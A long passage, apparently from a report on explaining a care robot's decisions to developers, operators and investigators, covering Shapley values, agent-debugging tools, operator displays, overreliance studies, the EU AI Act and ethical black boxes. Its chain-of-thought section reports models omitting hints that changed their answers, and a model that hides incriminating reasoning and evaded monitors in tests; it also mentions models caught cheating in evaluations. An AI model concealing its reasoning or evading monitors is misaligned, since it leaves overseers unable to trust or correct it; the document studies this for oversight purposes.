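At the rule stage, the view has to show which rule required the action, the value of each condition, the deadline and the version of the rules. In the original incident, either the smoke rule or the fall rule could have produced the call at 10:02:00, and only one would have led developers to the fault. At the measure stage, the view has to show where each value came from, when it last changed, and which minimum or default the software applied. A measure can be wrong because it is old, for example if the rule reads it before the recogniser has finished.

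The developer may need the original sound or images only when she checks the perception stage, because she cannot tell from the robot's internal numbers whether the user had really fallen. By working backwards, she often finds the fault before she has to open a recording from somebody's home, and in this case the transcript was enough.

If she can't locate the fault from the record, she can replace one stage's output with the correct value and rerun the later stages. If the robot stays silent once she sets humanAssents to false, the rule and execution stages probably work in this case. After the repair she should rerun every stage, since one fault can hide another.

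The search would instead lead to the detector if it had reported a fall when the user had only sat down on the kitchen floor to reach a low cupboard. Every later stage would have worked correctly on a false report, and the developer would next need to find out what caused it.

### Dividing a detector's output between its inputs

A feature attribution assigns each input a share of an output. The best-known method, the Shapley value, comes from game theory, where it divides a group's winnings among the players.

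Take a fall detector with two inputs, the height of the person's head above the floor and how still she is. Its output is a number between 0 and 1, and a higher number means a fall is more likely. For the woman on the kitchen floor, it gives these results:

| Inputs available | Output |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.2 |
| Height alone | 0.5 |
| Stillness alone | 0.3 |
| Both | 0.8 |

The method adds the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and averages what each one contributes. If height comes first, it raises the output from 0.2 to 0.5, a contribution of 0.3. If it comes second, it raises the output from 0.3 to 0.8, a contribution of 0.5. Its share is the average, 0.4. Stillness contributes 0.1 if it comes first and 0.3 if it comes second, so its share is 0.2. The shares add up to 0.6, the difference between the output with both inputs (0.8) and with neither (0.2).

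For any number of inputs d, the share of input i is:

```
φ(i) = sum over every set S of the other inputs of
       |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!  ×  [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]
```

Here v(S) is the output when only the inputs in S are available, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. With two inputs, it is always one half.

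Calculating the shares exactly requires the output for every combination of inputs. Two inputs have four combinations, but twenty have more than a million, so software usually estimates the shares from a sample.

The detector also can't run without all its inputs, so the software has to fill in a value for any that is missing. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compares eight versions of the Shapley value that differ in how they do this. One version fills in a fixed value, such as the average. Another draws from all the recorded data, and a third draws only from cases with similar values for the available inputs. The choice can change the shares considerably. People whose heads are near the floor may be stiller than most, so filling in stillness from similar cases might raise the output for height alone from 0.5 to 0.7. If the other three outputs stayed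 the same, the shares would change to 0.5 for height and 0.1 for stillness, although neither the detector nor the woman had changed. A developer can't interpret the shares unless the view shows how the software filled in missing inputs.

Even then, she can't tell from the shares whether the detector is right. They would be 0.4 and 0.2 whether the user had fallen or was looking for a saucepan. She also can't tell from them how the output would change if the inputs did. Height has a share of 0.4, but removing height while keeping stillness lowers the output by 0.5, from 0.8 to 0.3. Nor do the shares show how far the user's head would have to rise before the detector stopped reporting a fall. A counterfactual explanation can show this, because it states what would have had to differ for the output to change.

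The developer can still use the shares to decide what to test. A large share for height suggests that the detector may mistake anyone low down for someone who has fallen. She can test this with recordings of people who sit on the floor, kneel or exercise, and she will learn more from the error rate on those recordings than from the shares.

### What developers did with these tools

Early studies found that explanations of this sort mostly served the people who built the models. Bhatt et al. (2019) interviewed roughly thirty people about how their organisations had deployed explanation methods, and roughly twenty data scientists who weren't using any. Bhatt, Andrus and colleagues (2020) later wrote in *Machine Learning Explainability for External Stakeholders* that developers used the methods to debug models, but that the methods were not making models transparent to people outside.

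They also held a workshop with 33 developers, designers, legal experts and policymakers. One participant said data scientists knew about explanation tools but were "clueless" about using them. Another described language models that confused Paris Hilton with Hilton Hotels and the city of Paris. The organisation had no procedure for data scientists to find and correct such links, so only displaying the error would not have helped much.

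Around the same time, Kaur and colleagues observed 11 data scientists at work and surveyed 197 for *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), a study of how data scientists use two tools. One was SHAP, a software package that calculates Shapley values. The other was InterpretML's version of generalised additive models, which are simple enough for a developer to plot the effect of each input separately. According to the summary in *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability* (2026), data scientists often trusted the tools too much and misused them, despite having the technical background the tools assume.

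More recent work suggests that developers still use the same methods for several purposes. SHAP and a similar method, LIME, were the most popular among the language-processing experts in *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025). In *Position* (2026), a survey of 34 researchers and practitioners, 52.9% named debugging as a goal of their explanations, 58.8% wanted to understand patterns in data, and the same share wanted to increase trust. Only three people (8.8%) mentioned compliance with regulations. These figures record what people hoped to achieve. A developer who uses the same chart to find faults and to win trust may stop looking for faults too early.

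Some evidence supports that worry, though it doesn't come from developers. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues had 37 people, including professional fraud analysts, judge whether cases were risky. Participants saw a model's score, sometimes with a chart of Shapley values, and completed 3,735 case reviews. None of the eight versions reliably made participants more accurate, but several made them more confident. Most of the researchers work for Feedzai, which sells fraud detection and would presumably have preferred a better result. The researchers still consider standard measures of faithfulness useful for debugging, as long as nobody takes them as evidence that an explanation helps people decide.

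### Following a language-model agent

Shapley values are of limited use when a robot plans with a large language model. *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* notes that SHAP and LIME need too much computing power and memory to be applied directly to such models. The four stages are also harder to separate, because the model may read the sensor reports, interpret the user's wishes and choose an action in a single step.

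A program of this kind is called an agent. It sends the language model a prompt, uses a tool (such as a web browser or ALMI's telephone) to carry out the action the model selects, and returns the result to the model, which then selects the next action. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) proposes that developers debug agents from the trajectory, the recorded sequence of observations, reasoning steps and tool calls. Developers would have to store trajectories in a usable form, trace each failure to a component or step, and use the diagnosis to fix the agent.

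Developers may need more than a log to understand why an AI agent failed. Greenyer, Lochau and Vogel (2019), in *Explainable Software for Cyber-Physical Systems (ES4CPS)*, report on a seminar where one group discussed a navigation system that leaves the motorway because of an accident. The group thought the log of traffic messages would explain the detour perfectly to an engineer, but not to an ordinary driver. Agents' logs are much longer. Hutter and Pradel cite averages of between 23,000 and 1.2 million tokens (words or parts of words) per run, depending on the agent. *XAI for Coding Agent Failures* (2026) adds that even experienced developers struggle to see from such logs why an agent failed, and that a general-purpose chatbot's explanations of them vary widely in quality.

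**Searching many transcripts.** Docent, a tool by the research organisation Transluce, uses a language model to search large collections of agent runs for recurring problems. According to Transluce's *Docent Agent* page, Docent's reports cite the runs behind each claim so that developers can check it. In one case, Docent found that a test environment was missing software packages. After Transluce added them, GPT-4o's success rate on the test rose from 68.6% to 78%.

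Transluce describes another case on 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent* page. The newer of two OpenAI coding models scored 6.5 percentage points lower than the older one. Docent traced the drop to time-outs, which ended 49% of the newer model's runs and 29% of the older one's. A developer who saw only the scores might have tried to improve the model's coding. Both cases show that Docent can find real faults, but Transluce chose them, and they don't show how much faster developers find faults with it.

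Government bodies that test AI systems use similar software. The UK AI Security Institute's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* describes the institute's open-source tool for finding out why agents fail as well as how often. *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* describes how CAISI, the institute's American counterpart, used AI to find runs in which models cheated.

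**Replaying and editing one run.** A developer who has found a suspicious run may want to change something in the middle and see what happens. *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Epperson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) presents AGDebugger, a tool that saves the state of every agent before each message. The developer can go back to an earlier message, edit it and let the agents continue from there. A diagram shows where each new attempt branches off.

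The researchers tested AGDebugger on a team of five agents that had failed at two research questions. One question asked for the number of at-bats of the New York Yankees player with the most walks in 1977. The agent in charge had given the web-browsing agent vague instructions that didn't mention sorting the table, and the team tended to return the figures of a more famous player. Six participants looked for the errors, using AGDebugger for one question and a version without resets for the other. They described the errors equally well with both, though five of the six preferred the full tool. Eight other participants then tried to steer the agents to the right answer, and two succeeded within half an hour. The eight rated the reset function 4.9 out of 5 on average. All 14 participants worked at Microsoft, where most of the tool's developers also work.

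Hutter and Pradel's AgentStepper had clearer results. It shows an agent's exchanges with the language model and with its tools in two parallel columns, and summarises each message in a sentence. It also shows every change to the code, so participants could notice the fix that the repair agent had never applied. Twelve computer science students and doctoral candidates looked for one bug in each of two agents, half with AgentStepper and half with the raw logs.

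| Measure | Raw logs | AgentStepper |
|---|---|---|
| Found the first bug | 1 of 6 | 3 of 5 |
| Found the second bug | 1 of 6 | 3 of 5 |
| Score on questions about a run | 64% | 67% |
| Frustration, out of 7 | 5.4 | 2.4 |

Hutter and Pradel left one person out of the bug searches because that person already knew the agents. They report that the difference in bugs found is statistically significant, but it depends on the results of a few people. Participants understood the agent's run about equally well with either method. The tool may therefore help mainly by making particular facts visible, such as the fact that a change never happened.

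ALMI's developers would have to adapt these tools. AGDebugger restores the agents' surroundings only approximately, for instance by reopening the web page an agent was reading, and it could not undo a call for an ambulance. A replay for ALMI should therefore run in a simulator, with the recorded sensor data and a simulated telephone that makes no real calls. The developer should also replay the unedited run several times, since a single success after an edit may be luck.

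**Looking inside the model.** Transcripts record a language model's inputs and outputs. Other displays show features, which are patterns of activity inside the model that researchers can often associate with a concept. An attribution graph shows which features influenced others in producing a particular output. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., Anthropic, 2025) presents such graphs. For ALMI, a graph might suggest that a feature for "confused person" contributed to the decision to call. But somebody has to name the features, and the graph simplifies what the model computes, so the developer should test the suggestion the same way as a lead from Shapley values, by changing the suspected cause and seeing whether the action changes.

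### Why a chain of thought is not a log

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This chain of thought is much easier for developers to read than a graph of features, but it may omit some of what influenced the model. The model generates it one token at a time, just as it generates the answer, whereas a log is written by a separate program that records events as they happen.

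Researchers can measure some of what a model's chain of thought leaves out. They give the model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the hint changes the model's answer, a faithful chain of thought should mention the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that in earlier tests by Chen and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned such hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

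Young's preprint covers 12 models with publicly available weights. Depending on the model, the chain of thought acknowledged the hint in between 39.7% and 89.9% of the cases where it had changed the answer. Even the best model left out the hint that had changed its answer in about one case in ten. These rates depend partly on the measuring method. When Young classified the same 10,276 cases in three ways, the results differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. A keyword search also found acknowledgments of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts, compared with about 28.6% of the final answers. An interface that shows developers only the final answer therefore hides many of these acknowledgments.

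The chain of thought can affect the answer, because the model reads its own text as it continues. In experiments Young describes, Lanham and colleagues cut reasoning short or inserted mistakes, and the effect on the answer varied greatly between tasks. Baker and colleagues, whom Young also cites, argue that an incomplete chain of thought can still be very informative to people monitoring a model. This seems right for developers, because a sentence such as "she said no, but I'll call anyway" is worth following up even if the text omits something else.

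Newer models' written reasoning may give developers less to follow up. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra states that the model's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. In some tests it also avoided detection by OpenAI's monitors. These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, and OpenAI found Astra better behaved overall. OpenAI still concludes that developers need ways to audit models that don't depend on the chain of thought. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra's design, a "looped" version of the usual architecture, also alarmed several safety experts. They worried less about Astra itself than about other companies taking the technique further, until nobody can read a model's reasoning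 steps.

If ALMI used a language model to decide whether to call, its developer could test whether the chain of thought gives the real reasons for a decision. Suppose the robot calls after a refusal, and its reasoning mentions only that the user's voice sounded weak. The model's instructions also contain a note from the user's carer: "If in doubt, call." The developer runs the case in the simulator ten times with the note and ten times without it. If the robot calls nine times with the note and once without it, the note was a cause that the reasoning left out. The developer then keeps the note and replaces the weak voice with a firm one. If the robot still calls nine times out of ten, the weak voice made little difference, even though it was the only reason given.

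## What operators need while the system is running

A developer can take a week to find out why ALMI ignored a refusal, but during the incident the operator in the control room has only thirty seconds between the smoke alarm and the call. In that time she has to notice that something is happening in one of the homes she supervises, understand it, predict what the robot will do and decide whether to intervene, so she can't use an explanation that takes a minute to read.

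### Three levels of transparency

Situation awareness is a person's knowledge of a changing situation. In 1995, the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley divided it into perceiving the basic elements, understanding what they mean together, and projecting what will happen next. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) uses these steps to work out what a display should show the operator of a robot or software agent. The table applies the paper's three levels to ALMI at 10:01:30. The details in the last column are invented.

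| Level | What it covers | What the operator could see |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Current state, goal and next action | Smoke alarm. User on the floor since 10:00:00, refused help. Robot will call the emergency services at 10:02:00 |
| 2 | Reasons, and the constraints the system considered | The smoke rule requires a call by 10:03:30. She refused before the alarm |
| 3 | Expected results and their uncertainty | Crew arrives about eight minutes after the call. Cause of smoke unknown, no camera view of the kitchen |

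In Endsley's account, each step builds on the one before, but a display can leave out a level. Chen and colleagues suggest that an operator under time pressure may need only the proposed action and the expected outcome, which are levels 1 and 3. This would suit ALMI, because its operator can learn the smoke rule in training. But the refusal has to stay on the screen. Without it, she would see a robot calling for help for a woman on the floor of a smoky home and would have no reason to question the call.

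The model is meant to match the operator's trust to the robot's reliability, so a good display should lower her trust in an unreliable robot. Accepting a wrong action is misuse, and overriding a correct one is what researchers call disuse. Disuse often follows a high rate of false alarms. ALMI's smoke rule has no exception for burnt pans, so an operator who has seen twenty false alarms from burnt pans may stop the call during the first real fire.

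Chen and colleagues list a less obvious mistake, in which the operator rightly overrides the system but then chooses another wrong action. For example, she might stop ALMI from ringing the carer during a fire and tell it to question the user again, when it should call the emergency services. A stop button doesn't prevent this, so the display should also show the other actions available.

### What the extra information did for operators

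Early evidence for the model was limited. A review by Australia's DST Group, a defence research organisation, found five studies that varied the level of transparency. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) describes experiments from three research programmes, all using simulated military missions.

In one experiment, participants watched for threats while keeping track of a robot that carried a squad's supplies. Each participant used four displays: level 1 alone, levels 1 and 2, all three levels without uncertainty, and all three with it. Participants understood the robot's reasoning and predicted its actions better with all three levels than with the first two. These effects were modest, explaining roughly 6 to 7% of the variation in scores. Showing uncertainty brought no further benefit, and none of the displays increased the workload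 participants reported.

In another study, college students reviewed plans that a software agent proposed for a group of unmanned vehicles. They were best at accepting correct plans and rejecting wrong ones when they saw all three levels of information, and they took no longer to decide. In a replication with a slightly different interface, participants again performed best with the most information, but they took significantly longer to respond, and ALMI's operator may not have that extra time.

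More detail can also do harm. In a third experiment, participants guided a convoy while an agent recommended route changes. One group saw only the recommendation, a second also saw a reason, such as "Dense fog ahead", and a third saw the reason and the age of the information, as in "Dense fog ahead, 1 hour". The reason alone made participants less complacent and improved their choice of route. Those who also saw the age did about as badly as those who saw no reason, and they trusted the agent more than those who saw the reason alone. The age was ambiguous, because fog from an hour ago may have lifted. In a follow-up where participants had information about both routes, the reasons seemed to harm mainly those prone to complacency.

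ALMI's display could cause the same difficulty with "Refused help at 10:00:00", because the operator would have to work out that the user refused before there was any smoke. "Refused help before the smoke alarm, not asked since" would spare her that step.

The 2018 paper also extends the model to information the operator gives the system. Suppose the user's carer has just phoned the control room to say she is in the kitchen and has burnt some toast. If the operator can enter this, the robot can use it in its next plan, and the operator doesn't have to block one action after another.

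### Handing a conflict of norms to a person

In these experiments, the system already had a proposal for the operator to judge. A robot may also be in a situation where every available action breaks a rule, as ALMI was under its original smoke and fall rules.

*Normative conflict resolution through human–autonomous agent interaction* (Townsend, Parnell and colleagues, 2025) examines a care robot whose user refuses her medicine. She may come to harm if the robot respects her refusal, but preventing that harm means overriding her. The paper maps the decision on a decision ladder, a diagram that breaks a decision into steps. On the way up, the robot notices that the medicine is due, registers the refusal and checks whether the medicine is critical to her health. At the top, somebody predicts the consequences of each option and compares them with the goals. On the way down, the robot carries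 out the tasks that follow from the choice.

Townsend and colleagues assign the top of the ladder to people, because they think robots can't yet weigh goals in context. But these people make their choice before the robot meets the situation. Health professionals, carers and patients would decide which goal comes first in each type of case, and the robot would follow their decision as a set of rules:

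| Medicine | Circumstances | What the robot does after a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Needed at once | Gives the medicine and calls support within 1 minute |
| Critical | Can wait | Gives the medicine and calls support within 2 hours |
| Not critical | Fewer than 10 refusals | Leaves her alone and counts the refusal |
| Not critical | 10 refusals | Calls support and resets the count |

The plain-language rule lets critical medicine of moderate urgency wait for two hours, but its SLEEC version applies the two-hour limit only when urgency is below medium, so medicine of medium urgency falls under the one-minute limit. An operator who had learned the plain-language rule would expect the robot to wait, and would probably think it was malfunctioning when it didn't.

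Townsend and colleagues haven't yet tried the ladder with stakeholders, and they name interviews with domain experts as a next step. Their rules combine giving critical medicine and calling the support worker into a single action, which leaves her little to decide about the medicine. The robot informs her of the conflict instead of asking her to resolve it. The rules also don't cover what happens when nobody answers a call to support.

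A robot that does ask needs a rule about when to ask. It makes sense to involve a person only if she can answer before the deadline and might know or judge something that the robot can't. Refused antibiotics with a two-hour limit easily pass this test. A fire is harder. Suppose ALMI's team had kept the four-minute ban on calling after a refusal, so that the smoke and fall rules still conflicted at 10:01:30. The robot could put the conflict to the operator at once and give her until 10:02:00:

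| Option | Likely consequence | What the robot doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Call now | A crew comes although she refused help | Whether there is a fire |
| Tell her about the smoke and ask again | She may agree; about twenty seconds pass | Whether she understands the danger |
| Don't call | Nobody comes if there is a fire | How fast the smoke is spreading |
| **No answer by 10:02:00** | **The robot calls** | |

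The options should describe what would happen to the user. "Prioritise autonomy" and "prioritise safety" would be shorter, but the operator would have to translate them into actions under time pressure. The last row is there because doing nothing is also a choice, and she should know what she is choosing.

Calling is the better fallback in this case. The operator can cancel an unnecessary call a minute later, but she can't recover a minute lost in a fire. After a fall without smoke, the robot might instead pass the question to a second operator or to the carer. The rule authors should choose each fallback in advance, and SLEEC's "otherwise" clause can express it:

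```
when RulesConflict and smokePresent
then OperatorDecides within 30 seconds
otherwise CallEmergencySupport
```

This rule could itself conflict with the ban on calling, so the team would have to give it priority and run the checker again.

Contacting the operator also affects the user's privacy. Calinescu and colleagues expect a care robot to normally ask for its user's consent before calling a human operator for extra help. A woman who has just refused help may not want a stranger to see her on the floor. ALMI could first send the operator the text of the question and switch on the camera only if the operator needs it to decide.

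### Showing model evidence next to a decision

The Future Combat Air System (FCAS) is a European defence project due to replace aircraft such as the Eurofighter from 2040. *FCAS Ethical AI Demonstrator* (Osswald, Bartolosch and colleagues, 2023) describes an interface built to support discussion of the ethics of AI in such a system. Its user plays the operator of an unmanned aircraft that flies ahead of the main forces to find enemy air defences. In the scenario, military vehicles stand among civilian infrastructure.

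The video comes from an Airbus pilot-training simulator and marks each object that the recognition software classifies as an air defence system. A list on the left gives the vehicle type, and a heatmap on the right highlights the parts of the image that mattered most for the detection. The operator uses three buttons below the video to confirm the detection, reject it or mark it for further investigation.

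The recognition model is proprietary and the developers could see only its inputs and outputs, so they computed the heatmap with LIME, a method data scientists use for debugging. LIME runs the model on altered copies of an image and fits a simpler model to the results. The heatmap therefore shows what mattered in the simpler model, which only approximates the recognition model.

An operator could notice from the heatmap that the software had responded to a shadow or a building, but the heatmap would help her less if the software had responded to the right object and misidentified it. A heatmap centred on a lorry looks much the same whether the lorry carries missiles or vegetables. Osswald and colleagues describe no display of how certain the detection is or what would follow from confirming it, so the interface covers levels 1 and 2 of Chen and colleagues' model and mostly omits level 3.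 The third button is a good idea because an operator who can only confirm or reject has to guess when she is unsure.

Osswald and colleagues say the explanation helps keep the operator in meaningful control. The demonstrator collects users' reactions, but Osswald and colleagues report no test of whether the heatmap improved users' decisions.

### Why explanations can increase overreliance

Overreliance means following a system when it is wrong. Researchers can miss it if they count only how many decisions were right. In this invented example, an operator reviews 100 cases in which the robot proposes either to call or not to call, and the robot is right in 80 of them:

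| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts a correct proposal | 70 of 80 | 78 of 80 |
| Rejects a wrong proposal | 10 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Right decisions in total | 80 | 80 |

The explanations leave the total unchanged, but the operator now catches only two of the robot's twenty errors. If she was there to catch errors, the explanations have made her much less useful.

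Many studies therefore use two separate measures, which require participants to answer once before they see the system's advice and again afterwards:

```
relative AI reliance =
     cases in which she switches to correct advice
   / cases in which she was wrong at first and the advice was correct

relative self-reliance =
     cases in which she keeps her own correct answer
   / cases in which she was right at first and the advice was wrong
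```

An ideal operator would score 1 on both. However, an operator in a control room usually sees the robot's proposal first. Having to commit to an answer before seeing the proposal may make study participants think harder than an operator would, so these studies may underestimate overreliance in practice.

Cognitive forcing, which requires people to think first, is also a remedy. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) reports an experiment with 199 participants that compared three forms of cognitive forcing with two simpler ways of showing explanations. The three forms made participants decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, wait for it, or ask for it. They reduced overreliance significantly more than explanations alone. But participants tended to like and trust a system less when it helped them more, and the benefit went mostly to people who enjoy demanding thinking. A care provider that chose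 the interface its operators preferred might well choose a less effective one.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined more than 300 results from over 100 experiments. On average, people working with AI performed worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). The combination outperformed people alone when they were better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. This complicates human oversight, because a provider is most likely to install a robot that detects falls better than its staff do. Still, the combination may do better than a person alone even when it does worse than the AI, and average accuracy doesn't settle who should have the authority to override a refusal.

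Newer experiments suggest how explanations contribute to the problem. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), 308 people answered factual questions with a language model's help. Explanations made them rely more on the model's answers, right or wrong. They relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. Readers seem to find an answer more credible simply because it comes with a fluent explanation, while a source or a contradiction gives them something to check.

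*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) found overreliance even among people who understood the system better. Its participants could explore explanations on a dashboard or in a conversation. Their improved understanding, higher trust and belief that the explanations were useful partly accounted for the increase in overreliance. Participants who knew more about which inputs the system used made better decisions overall and were more willing to accept correct advice, but they were also more likely to give up a correct answer of their own when the system was wrong. These correlations don't prove that understanding caused the overreliance, but they are a reason not to assume that an operator who understands ALMI will catch its mistakes. In the study by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues, some explanations likewise made reviewers more confident but not more accurate.

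People may also follow a system for reasons that a better explanation wouldn't remove. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that they may do so by mistake, or to avoid responsibility for the outcome. An operator who expects to be blamed for stopping a call, but not for letting the robot make an unnecessary one, has a good reason to let it call.

Researchers may also pay too much attention to overreliance. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites a systematic review that found underreliance to be more common. Yet of the studies reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), 13 measured overreliance and only 8 measured underreliance. For ALMI, the balance between the two probably depends on the number of false alarms, and the provider should measure both.

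Most of these experiments gave participants time to think about a single decision, so they provide little evidence about an operator who has thirty seconds. At 10:01:30 she has no time for a compulsory waiting period. In slower cases, such as refused antibiotics, the interface could ask for the operator's own judgement before it shows the robot's proposal. The provider can also prepare her for urgent cases with drills in which the robot is sometimes wrong. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) argues in general terms for studying what people learn as they work with AI. An operator who never hears whether there was a fire can't learn when to doubt the smoke alarm, so the interface should tell her how each incident ended.

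### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The measures must suit the risk, the context and the system's autonomy. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the person in charge of oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour;
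- remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output, which the Act calls automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a safe state.

The first three points resemble Chen and colleagues' aims, though the Act doesn't prescribe a particular display. The last point is harder for ALMI than for an industrial machine. If the operator presses stop at 10:01:45 because the robot is about to run into the user, a complete shutdown would also cancel the emergency call. In a safe state, ALMI would have to stop moving but keep the smoke rule active.

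The Act also requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. McClune (2026) complains in an opinion column, *AI's human in the loop means you*, that nobody explains exactly how to do this or who the person should be. She cites a report that several contractors who graded answers for OpenAI lost their jobs for using AI to do it. The example doesn't concern high-risk systems, but it suggests that a provider should limit how many homes one operator supervises, because people with too many outputs to check may stop checking them.

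These duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a law amending the Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026, shortly before most high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains. AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide by Slovenia's communications regulator, gives the new dates:

| Type of high-risk system | Duties apply from |
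|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as employment, education and credit assessment | 2 December 2027 |
| AI covered by the product-safety laws in Annex I, such as those on medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

When the Act's duties would apply to ALMI depends on its design and purpose. If its AI is a safety component of a regulated product, the later date would probably apply. But the European Commission's *AI Act* page also lists emotion recognition among the high-risk uses. If the team made ALMI judge the user's distress from her face or voice, as researchers have proposed for the dressing robot, the duties could apply earlier, from December 2027. The timetable doesn't cover the FCAS demonstrator's subject, because the Act exempts AI systems used exclusively for military purposes.

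## Records and justifications for lawyers, ethicists, auditors and investigators

A lawyer or an investigator first asks about ALMI's call long after the smoke has cleared, when the operator may no longer remember what was on her screen. An auditor or an ethicist may have to judge the robot before it enters anyone's home. None of them can watch the robot decide, so they depend on what somebody chose to store. They want to know which rule applied, who wrote it, what information the robot had, and whether it could have acted otherwise.

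### The ethical black box

In *The case for an ethical black box* (2017), Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed that robots carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder, which would continuously store sensor data and the robot's internal state. Jirotka writes in *Responsible robotics*, an article for the Bavarian research institute bidt, that without such a recorder, users depend on the manufacturer's goodwill to find out what went wrong. Charisi and colleagues think the recorder should also store the internal state of the governor.

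In *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*, Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022) turned the proposal into a draft open standard. The box stores the identity of the robot and of the person responsible for it, followed by a series of records. Each record includes both the box's time and the robot's time, since the two clocks may differ. Almost everything else in a record is optional. Fields cover motor commands and actual positions, sensor readings, sound clips, camera images, the user's commands and the robot's replies. Another field holds a four-digit code for each decision, with space for a reason.

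By default, the box might record motors and short-range sensors every two seconds and images every ten seconds. It records commands and replies as they occur. At these rates, it would hold about 60 sensor records and 12 images from ALMI's two minutes. A fall takes about a second and could easily happen between two images, so ALMI should also log the fall detector's report as soon as it arrives.

Data flows only from the robot to its black box, so the box can't affect what the robot does. Winfield and colleagues point out in a footnote that a robot would break this principle if it used its own black box to answer "Why did you just do that?" The user's view would need a separate copy of the data.

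Each record ends with a checksum, a number calculated from its contents. The draft specifies a non-cryptographic checksum, which can reveal accidental damage but offers little protection against tampering. Anyone who alters a record can calculate a new checksum to match. If the manufacturer might be liable for an accident, the box should sign its records cryptographically, and someone outside the company should hold a copy of the signatures.

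The loss of privacy is serious, because one image every ten seconds makes 8,640 pictures a day of the inside of somebody's home. The draft doesn't specify who may look at them. When the storage is full, new records overwrite the oldest. This limits how much the box holds, but it can also destroy the evidence of an accident if the robot keeps running afterwards. ALMI could store all its measures, transcripts and decisions, which take up little space, and keep sound and images only from the minutes around a fall or an alarm. It should then lock those recordings against overwriting until an investigator has seen them.

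Winfield, Webb and colleagues (2024) tested such a box in a staged accident, described in *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation*. Volunteers played a warehouse worker in a powered exoskeleton, his colleagues and other witnesses. In the story, the worker scuffles with his supervisor, who falls and hurts his back. The worker then keeps working alone until a box drops on his face and knocks him out. Two volunteer investigators, who had not seen the events, interviewed the witnesses and examined a log with 12 values per second.

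The investigators were highly confident that the exoskeleton had lost power during the second accident, because every value in the log dropped to zero. They were much less sure whether the worker had pushed his supervisor during the scuffle. The log showed no arm movement, which suggested that he had not, but a fault had kept the muscle sensors' data out of the log. One staged accident without a comparison group can't show how much the black box improved the investigation, but it does show that missing sensor data can leave a question open.

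Winfield and colleagues call the zeros unambiguous evidence, but the exoskeleton sent its data to a laptop over Bluetooth, and a logging fault might conceivably produce zeros too. ALMI's log should therefore distinguish a missing value from zero or false, so that an investigator can tell a user who refused help from one who never answered.

### A decision record for the incident

The draft standard has no fields for a rule's version or for options the robot rejected, but manufacturers can define their own fields. The decision record below includes rule versions. Its details are invented, and it assumes the team has repaired the fall rule and the user chose the preset "Ask me again".

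| Time | Inputs and measures | Rule and version | What it required | What the robot did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | Person on floor; answer "no", confidence 0.91; userResponsive = true; humanAssents = false | R3, version 3 | No call before 10:01:00 | Accepted the refusal |
| 10:01:00 | Person still on floor | Preset "Ask me again", chosen by the user | Ask again by 10:03:00 | Waited |
| 10:01:30 | Smoke alarm | R2, version 1 | Call by 10:03:30 | Alerted the operator; scheduled the call |
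| 10:02:00 | No input from the operator | R2, version 1 | Call by 10:03:30 | Called; line open at 10:02:02 |

The version numbers matter because the team has changed R3, and its first version would have forbidden this call. An investigator who read only the current text could conclude that the robot broke the rule when it had followed the version in force at the time, or that it complied when it had not.

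Each version number should link to the rule's history: its wording, the principle behind it, who wrote it, any objections, the check results and who released it. An ethicist can start with this history even if no incident has occurred. She might find that the people who wrote R2 discussed burnt pans at length but never discussed a user who had just refused help.

The record should also include what the operator saw and when. *Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) cites research on "moral crumple zones", in which human operators take the blame for errors not entirely under their control. If the alert reached the operator's screen only at 10:01:55, "no input from the operator" might mean that the operator had too little time to respond.

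### Querying and replaying the incident

According to Winfield and colleagues, an accident investigation asks what happened, why it happened, and how to prevent it from happening again. ALMI's investigator would first check the signatures and compare the clocks. If the devices that timed the fall and the call differed by a minute, the call might really have come during the ban. She could then search for the action she is investigating:

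```
find action = CallEmergencySupport
between 10:00:00 and 10:05:00
show rule, version, measures, options, operator
```

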